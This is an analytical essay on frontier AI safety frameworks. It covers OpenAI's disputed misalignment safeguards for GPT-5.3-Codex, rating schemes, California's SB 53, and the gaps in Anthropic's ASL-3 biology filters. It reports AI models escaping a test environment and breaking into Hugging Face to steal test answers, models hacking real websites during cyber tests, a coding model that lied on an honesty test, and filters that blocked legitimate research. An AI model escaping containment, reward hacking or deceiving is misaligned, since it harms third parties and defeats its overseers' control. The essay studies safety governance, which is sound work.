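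The framework lists three safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability: security controls, measures against misuse by customers, and measures against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". It sets no further condition on the third. OpenAI told Beatrice Nolan (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026) that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the measures applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in the company's tests, and that internal experts agreed.

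OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the column that describes the danger, though not in the one that lists the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from April 2025, interpreted the requirement as the Midas Project did, but added "probably". The wording was therefore not perfectly clear long before anyone had a stake in this model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, still said it did not look ambiguous to him.

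The dispute over grammar is less important because the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as an argument OpenAI may use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. Even on the Midas Project's reading, then, OpenAI could have met the requirement by demonstrating that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously. Whether it did so depends on the strength of its evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

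OpenAI therefore applied two standards of evidence to GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated the model as dangerous in cybersecurity because it could not rule the danger out, but it left out the misalignment safeguards because the model had not demonstrated autonomy. Had it used the first standard for both questions, it would have needed those safeguards too. This is the clearest support in the record for the charge that developers choose when thresholds apply.

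California's attorney general enforces the law that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking. A representative for the attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan reported no ruling when she returned to the case in July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026).

### Discretion to be stricter and discretion to be laxer

Defenders of precautionary activation can reply that letting developers be stricter than their rules is different from letting them be laxer. A speed limit still works if drivers may go slower. If developers use their judgement only to add safeguards that the rules do not strictly require, users may be inconvenienced, but nobody loses a protection that a developer promised.

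The record supports part of this reply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards for models that they had not shown to be dangerous, and the table contains no case in which a developer declared that a model had crossed a threshold and then released it to users without the safeguards. But developers have also interpreted their rules less cautiously.

One such case followed a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Several experts told Nolan that this appeared to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not answer her questions about this. On 7 August it wrote that Sol and earlier models had been High, but did not explain why the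 break-in did not change this.

There is a case for OpenAI's conclusion. One route to Critical requires working exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, and a few exploits against one company fall short of that. The other requires a model to devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a hardened target when given only a general goal. The incident fits this second route better, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face was hardened and the strategy was new. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. A developer that has activated safeguards because it could not rule out danger has accepted doubt as a reason to act, so it should at least explain why it declines to act on stronger evidence.

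Gallagher gives another example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in the Midas Project's newsletter. An updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, released on 12 February 2026, scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because the product ran on the older model, then said that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

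In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test, but xAI said the limit did not apply to coding models. Precise numbers would therefore not be enough to answer the critics, because a developer that decides which models a rule covers can exempt one that exceeds the limit.

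The two groups of cases seem to differ in how much a strict reading would have disrupted the developer's plans. Developers were strict where they had already built the safeguards and could release the model with them, but laxer where a strict reading would have required safeguards they lacked, delayed a release or stopped development. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The main exception is OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026, which came after a public break-in by its own models.

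Mowshowitz described the same pattern as a reader of safety frameworks, which he takes seriously but no longer literally, "in either direction". He expects a developer to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if the model had crossed it if the model is technically below it but plainly dangerous. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly made good release decisions so far.

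He was not content with this. An if-then commitment is meant to settle the matter before a developer is in a hurry to release something, and he wanted companies to honour thresholds even when they thought a particular case should not count. He accepted that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, because nobody would write a strict rule that could never change. But he thought they should need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a release is pending.

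His account also explains why a developer's good decisions do not fully answer its critics. A written policy is mainly useful to people who do not trust the developer's judgement, and they cannot rely on a policy that the developer applies only when it agrees with the result.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about their compliance. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish and follow frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar obligations on the companies that sign it. Promises that had depended on a company's reputation could therefore become legal duties, which is why the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law as well as its promises.

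These laws let companies decide what their frameworks contain, and the companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Gallagher, it defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex might now depend on how much of the Preparedness Framework the newer document incorporates.

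OpenAI's use of a separate document is not necessarily an evasion. SB 53 covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would fall under the law but not the framework, so OpenAI needed some document that covered it. The objection is that the binding commitments are much weaker than the voluntary ones.

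Penalties are also small. Gallagher puts the maximum fine under SB 53 at $1 million per violation and reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the fine equals less than half an hour of revenue. The damage to the company's reputation from being found in breach might be much greater, but no independent body decides what a framework means before a model goes on sale.

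Gallagher argues that someone other than the companies should write the standards, as in American accounting, where a private board of experts sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. She points out that auditors alone would not help if the framework they checked was designed to be easy to pass. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended the looser Californian approach, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to set good technical standards.

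The laws are also easier to enforce against some frameworks than others. If a framework requires safeguards only once a model has crossed a threshold, a regulator who suspects a breach must show that the model crossed it, which developers often cannot do in biology. Under a rule like Anthropic's from 2025, the regulator would need to show only that the developer had not made an adequate case for safety. Regulators could examine that case without running biology tests, but the rule would first have to appear in a document that binds the company.

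## How rating organisations score the practice

Several organisations rate AI developers' safety policies. The most detailed ratings come from SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management. The broadest are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Neither organisation has a criterion for precautionary activation, so activating safeguards as a precaution can affect a developer's grade only by helping it meet other criteria.

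### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks for SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 per cent if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The study covers only the text of the frameworks. For Anthropic, it used version 2.2, which was in force when the company activated ASL-3.

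Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Scores were especially low on the criteria relevant to whether anyone can check a threshold.

| What the framework should contain | Result |
|---|---|
| A limit on acceptable risk, stated as severity multiplied by probability | 0% for all 12 |
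| Capability thresholds defined by numbers | 25% at best, and 10% or less for eight |
| A numerical standard for filters, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks | 10% at best |
| Reasons why the safeguards at each threshold keep the remaining risk acceptable | 50% at best, and 10% for Anthropic |
| Outsiders repeating the capability tests | 50% at best |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% for all 12 |

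These scores depend heavily on the standard used. An earlier comparison by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence used 42 practices that the British government had described, and the top score was 82 per cent. SaferAI chose a harder standard because regulators and the public may expect AI companies to offer the same assurance as other dangerous industries.

### Anthropic's score, step by step

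Anthropic scored 41 per cent for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring, but only 21 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers acceptable risk and thresholds. It therefore appears to be better at acting on risks than at measuring them.

Anthropic's low score comes mainly from what it left undefined. It scored 25 per cent on describing in words how much risk it would accept, and zero on attaching probabilities and on consulting the public. Its capability thresholds scored 50 per cent for their wording and 25 per cent for their numbers.

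Testing contributed a good deal to the higher score. Anthropic got full marks for promising to repeat its evaluations at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power, a commitment that Stelling and colleagues count under risk treatment. The safeguards scored 32 per cent, partly because the policy described the ASL-3 measures only as general outcomes.

Switching on the safeguards added nothing to this score, because the study does not assess conduct. Anthropic could have raised its score slightly by including in its policy the filters and security controls it used. If that had raised its scores for defining each kind of measure from 50 to 90 per cent, its overall score would have risen by about two points. A fully quantified limit on acceptable risk would have added more than six points. Under these weights, a developer therefore gains more by stating its limits than by describing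 its safeguards in detail.

The Future of Life Institute does consider conduct. Its index lists Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the kind of filter the company uses under ASL-3, as a constructive attempt to address extreme risks, though the reviewers judged all such attempts inadequate. An activation could also help a company's score on the risk treatment indicator, which covers whether it implements comprehensive safeguards, but it would not help on the risk analysis indicator, which calls for measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses. The index recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

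Two months after the first activation, the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) asked Anthropic to explain how each of its evaluations related to a risk. In July 2026 the index's reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it covered, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. The finding on trials depends on which models count as flagships. Anthropic had run a planning trial on Claude Mythos Preview that April, but the trial was with experts, and only selected organisations could use the model.

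### What a good score establishes

A good score shows that a developer has made specific promises and published information that others can check, but not that it keeps those promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business customers that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

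Under SaferAI's criteria, companies also earn credit for making a commitment, whatever its quality, so a company could score well for defining a threshold that is far too high. Stelling and colleagues commend Anthropic for specifying in advance the evidence needed to show that a model is within its limits. But Anthropic's published cut-offs did not determine its decision on Claude Opus 4.

Readers also cannot tell from either rating whether an activation was justified, because the raters do not estimate any of the quantities in the expected-loss rule. SaferAI's 65 criteria include no penalty for filters that block legitimate research. A developer that activated safeguards needlessly for every model would lose no points, so a high score is not evidence against the view that the practice is excessive.

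### How far the raters agree

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, is a third set of ratings. The table compares the five developers that all three cover. The index's grades are a year newer and apply to later frameworks.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, framework text | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, overall, July 2026 | The same index, safety frameworks only |
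|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | C | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | F | D |

All three raters rank Anthropic first. They disagree most about Google DeepMind and Meta, which have almost equal scores in the SaferAI study but very different ones on AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while the other raters also credit things like safety research, which Google DeepMind publishes more of.

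Whether Anthropic scores better on acting or on measuring also depends on the rater. In July 2025, with ASL-3 already in force, AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 44 per cent for risk assessment and 12 per cent for preventing misuse, whereas SaferAI scored it higher on acting than on measuring. The two raters define measuring differently. AI Lab Watch's category covers testing models for dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic did more than most, while SaferAI's covers stating what level of risk is acceptable and what result would exceed it, which Anthropic largely did not do.

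Raters can even disagree about what a document contains. Stelling and colleagues wrote that no company had set a measurable standard for its filters, and gave xAI 0 per cent on that criterion. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records that xAI's framework limits its models to answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Under SaferAI's criterion, companies should give a figure at every capability threshold, so a single figure might justify a low score, but it is hard to see why xAI scored zero. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares policies without grading them, also describes xAI as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

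The agreement on Anthropic is weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be, because the Future of Life Institute uses indicators and some evidence from SaferAI to assess frameworks, and records from AI Lab Watch to assess safety research. Readers also cannot see how much individual scorers differed. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored the fourth, then two colleagues reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. The institute publishes only the average of its reviewers' grades.

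### Who sets the weights

SaferAI's researchers set the weights themselves, giving each of the four dimensions a quarter of the total. Three of the study's six authors had also helped write the risk-management framework from which they took the criteria. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on the equal weighting, because OpenAI scored higher on risk identification and risk analysis. If risk analysis counted for more than about 34 per cent and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first.

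Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24 per cent. Part of G42's score may reflect familiarity with the criteria, since a company that takes advice from its examiner will tend to include what the examiner looks for, but this isn't evidence of favouritism.

The Future of Life Institute lets seven outside reviewers set the weights within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. A small difference in score can change the letter grade. OpenAI received a C for its 2.28, while 2.30 would have been a C+, its grade in the previous edition.

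The institute's views on risk clearly affect what it measures. It has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted. One of the six domains is existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic got a D+ in that domain, and its average would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, a B−, without it. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, though a company that rejected the prohibition could still have excellent biology tests.

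Companies also earn credit for answering the institute's survey, which five of the nine did in 2026, and for their positions on AI regulation. The institute has its own position on regulation. When an earlier edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, criticised American AI companies for "lobbying against binding safety standards", according to The American Bazaar.

Some of the reviewers have taken public positions as well. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, whose lawyer disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. David Krueger co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which treats a lack of evidence as a reason to regulate. These reviewers know the subject well, and their views do not make their grades wrong. But someone who thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated would have reason to reweight the index before relying on it.

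### The case for flexibility

Developers' replies to this kind of criticism mostly defend flexibility in general. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* explains that developers define thresholds to keep risks "within acceptable levels". This does not answer SaferAI's main complaint that the frameworks do not say what level is acceptable. The forum has also warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Holden Karnofsky has argued that rigid commitments can distort the assessment of risk.

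Stelling and colleagues partly accept this. They think flexible language may suit a framework meant to help a company learn to manage new risks. It is much less suitable for a framework that regulators and the public are supposed to use to hold the company to account, which is how recent laws increasingly treat frameworks.

The ratings also show different shortfalls in governance and risk analysis. A company that copied the best existing practice in governance, which includes audits, risk officers and board committees, would score 75 per cent. Doing the same in risk analysis would earn it only 39 per cent. Companies could adopt good governance from banks or airlines now, but perhaps nobody yet knows how to do good risk analysis for AI. The lack of scientific methods is therefore a better excuse for vague thresholds than for missing independent checks.

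### The view from safety engineering

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, makes a more fundamental objection. It accuses AI companies and the organisations around them of "safety revisionism", or keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing its meaning. Engineers call a system safe if it does not affect its surroundings in hazardous ways. In AI, "safety" has come to refer to a model's capabilities or its alignment with human aims. Terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" have loosened in the same way, so companies appear to meet established standards when they don't.

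The traditional method starts with how much risk society will accept. Chauncey Starr, an engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of routine living. Engineers could then try to show that a reactor stayed below that limit. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only quantify the risk, and society's decision-makers should set the limit.

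ASL-3 has no comparable limit. Its standard for filters was that people with realistic resources should be "highly unlikely" to "consistently" get information that "greatly" increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. An engineer would have to decide what those three terms mean before testing a system against the standard. Precautionary activation places the burden of proof much as traditional practice does, but once the filters are on, the developer also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

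SaferAI's findings support much of this diagnosis. Eleven of the 12 companies scored nothing for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk, and Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent. Yet the rating has the same weakness in milder form. A company can earn up to 7 per cent of the total by defining the risk it is willing to accept, while consultation counts for less than 1 per cent. A developer that privately chose a precise but reckless limit would therefore outscore one that had consulted the public but not yet settled on a number.

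The comparison with nuclear power has limits, however. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military systems and critical infrastructure, where engineers can specify what a system is for. A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use, and the chance that someone will misuse it for a biological attack depends on the choices of people about whom there is little data. A democratic body could still set a limit on acceptable risk, but a developer might be unable to show that its model met that limit.

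## What followed the activations

In February 2026, after running its ASL-3 safeguards for nine months, Anthropic assessed its original Responsible Scaling Policy. It had wanted the policy to make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, to prompt rivals to adopt similar rules, and to create agreement about the risks of AI. It judged that the policy had changed its own behaviour and, to some extent, its rivals', but had produced little agreement about those risks.

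### Better filters at a reasonable cost

To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which it could run "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Some other developers then added similar filters for biological weapons.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, explained this effect in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Building and running filters that resist jailbreaks requires cooperation across a company. Engineers must build them into the production systems and keep them cheap to run, other staff must handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partners that sell access to the models must run the same filters. Most of these people have other priorities. The policy made the goal clear to all of them, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without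 something like it.

He was still unsure whether the goal was "worth all of the energy and prioritization it got". He had similar doubts about security. Some staff thought ASL-3 was supposed to stop even sophisticated employees from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had an easier standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data that had taken so much work. He also worried that these projects had drawn effort away from more ordinary security.

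Anthropic's judgement about cost covers only its own operations and leaves out researchers whose legitimate questions go unanswered. The burden on those researchers grew with Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with broader filters. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest models would help sophisticated users do dangerous research, so it restricted a wide range of biology questions as a precaution. It later retrained the filter, which now blocks many fewer harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A developer can therefore narrow a precautionary safeguard without withdrawing it, but the size of the improvement suggests that the original filter was needlessly broad.

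### A weak case for anyone else to act

Anthropic's test results had largely failed to persuade other companies and governments to act, because the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers". Karnofsky wrote that, more than nine months after the activation and despite the wet-lab trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Both sides can cite this concession. Defenders can point out that Anthropic would still have had no ASL-3 filters in February 2026 if it had waited for proof. Critics can reply that thresholds were supposed to give the world a clear signal that AI had become dangerous, and that Anthropic, which pioneered them, did not get that signal.

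These arguments are compatible because a company needs much less evidence to switch on its own filters than to persuade others to act. In the base case of the expected-loss rule, a 10 per cent probability of danger was enough to justify filters. A government deciding whether to restrict a whole industry would reasonably want a higher probability, because the restrictions would be far more costly. A developer that takes precautions early will therefore often do so before it can convince anyone else. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" early enough to prevent harm and late enough for calls for global action to succeed.

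Better evidence might not have been enough, however. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and economic growth over safety.

Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, had reviewed an early draft of the new policy. He told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and mitigating risk were "not keeping up with the pace of capabilities" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). His diagnosis covers safeguards as well as tests.

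Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted negatively because they thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the new risk reports, which explain the company's reasoning and cover some models that only its staff use. They preferred honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they warned that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework", and that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

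In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz described the rewrite as abandoning many earlier commitments. He was also sceptical of the risk reports at first, but changed his mind in August, when Anthropic disclosed several of its own failures in the second one.

### Eleven months without filters

The most relevant failure was that Anthropic's biology filters did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on its models. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, until April 2026. The traffic carried a label intended for internal use, which switched the filters off. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the report of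 that name, gives the same figures. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet these people, and many vendors' checks would not have stopped even the less capable attackers it was worried about.

The label also switched off the record of what the filters would have blocked. Anthropic therefore received no alerts from this traffic, which is also what would have happened if the filters had been working and nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

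After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same systems, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could be used for both good and harm, but no clearly concerning misuse.

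How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to catch misuse. Suppose five people had misused the models. A search with a 50 per cent chance of catching each of them would have missed all five about 3 per cent of the time, while one with a 10 per cent chance would have missed them all 59 per cent of the time. The red-teaming sample was also small. If 19 of the 378 transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 19 about 20 per cent of the time.

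Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and building a weapon would take sustained help. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, enough for someone to have spread a long project over many short conversations.

In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low". It later raised the rating to "low" because it had left the contractors' systems out of the earlier assessment. Separately, it made the same change to its rating of the risk from misaligned models, mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

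The discovery also led Anthropic to think it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agreed that this was the right worry, because such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. He cited a set of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

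An outside tip revealed another lapse in April 2026. A few contractors had gained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed without biology filters for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any model weights. This was the kind of ordinary security problem that Karnofsky feared the company had neglected.

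### Checking that the protection works

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3. The announcement reported a decision, and Anthropic had to measure separately whether the filters were running everywhere people could reach the models. In the expected-loss rule, e must therefore be the share of the loss that the safeguards prevent across all the ways people can reach the model.

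If 5 per cent of would-be attackers used a route without filters, e in the base case would fall from 0.8 to 0.76, and the probability of danger needed to justify activation would rise only from 6.25 to 6.6 per cent. If half of them did, e would fall to 0.4 and the required probability would double to 12.5 per cent. A developer that put the probability of danger at 10 per cent would then unknowingly be using safeguards that were not worth their cost. The share of traffic without filters is a poor guide to the loss of protection, because attackers who knew about a gap would seek it out.

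A developer could check its coverage by testing every route daily with requests the filters should block, and confirming that the filters block and record them. This would probably have revealed the contractor gap within a day. Ordinary jailbreak testing might not have, since testers look for ways through the filters, not for places where they are missing. Mowshowitz similarly said that if someone told him they had got past the filters, he would think there was a good chance they had literally gone around them.

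Outsiders could run these checks too. Mowshowitz inferred from the August report that the British government's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report, but had not done so for this one. Readers can verify even less about protection against theft. Anthropic listed ten security controls in the August report, but redacted its caveats on six of them without indicating which.

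### What the filters did when they ran

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that could have contributed to weapons. The researchers were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

In one case, the filters blocked requests for help with a grant application for research to make a virus more transmissible. The researchers were using an unauthorised service that resold access to Claude, and its operators then sent blocked requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operators were back within days, and Claude later helped edit documents from the same research.

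In another case, a scientist studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on stronger models limited the scientist to weaker ones, including Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had cleared in May 2025. Anthropic estimated that the models gave limited, mostly clerical help. If that is right, its decision to clear Sonnet 4 held up reasonably well, even with a user far more skilled than a novice.

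The filters did little to stop the other three projects. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for pox-virus research in about an hour, and the filters let it through because the proposal was about weakening the virus. The remaining two projects concerned venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices from making known weapons, so they mostly allowed this research. The company concluded that filters alone could not separate beneficial from harmful work of this kind, and that only vetted users should get its most advanced help with biology.

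These cases are limited evidence about the 2025 activations because the activations were meant to stop novices and because Anthropic chose notable cases rather than typical ones. The cases support Anthropic's claim that the filters work on the topics they target. But they also show that determined users move to other models, so a filter on one company's model prevents less harm than its success rate suggests.

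### What rivals have published

This record is hard to compare with OpenAI's or Google's. The Next Web reported that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their filters and monitoring when they activated them, but those descriptions do not establish how often the safeguards work.

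The reseller's choice of a more permissive competitor suggests that at least one rival's filters were weaker or narrower. But Anthropic did not name the rival, and it has an interest in the comparison. Comparing companies by the number of failures they disclose would unfairly penalise Anthropic for looking for failures and publishing what it found. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly to encourage other developers to check for the same gaps.

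### Why a lack of attacks proves little

Anthropic has not reported any biological attack carried out with Claude's help. The filters may have prevented one, or the models may have been too weak to enable one. Attackers may have used other models, or may still be preparing. Mowshowitz emphasised a simpler explanation, that very few people want to carry out such attacks. He thought nobody was likely to attempt one until well after AI had made it possible for some of those people.

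In the base case, a year without an attack is only weak evidence that a model is safe. The assumption is that a dangerous model without safeguards leads to an attack in one year out of a thousand. If a developer puts the probability of danger at 10 per cent, a year without an attack should lower its estimate only to 9.99 per cent. Halving the estimate to 5 per cent would take about 750 such years.

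Defenders cannot credit the filters with the absence of attacks either. If filters prevent 80 per cent of attacks, they raise the chance of a year without one from 99.9 to 99.98 per cent, a difference too small to detect in a single year's record. Developers can learn much faster from how often their filters catch test requests, how often they block harmless ones, and how long gaps go undetected.
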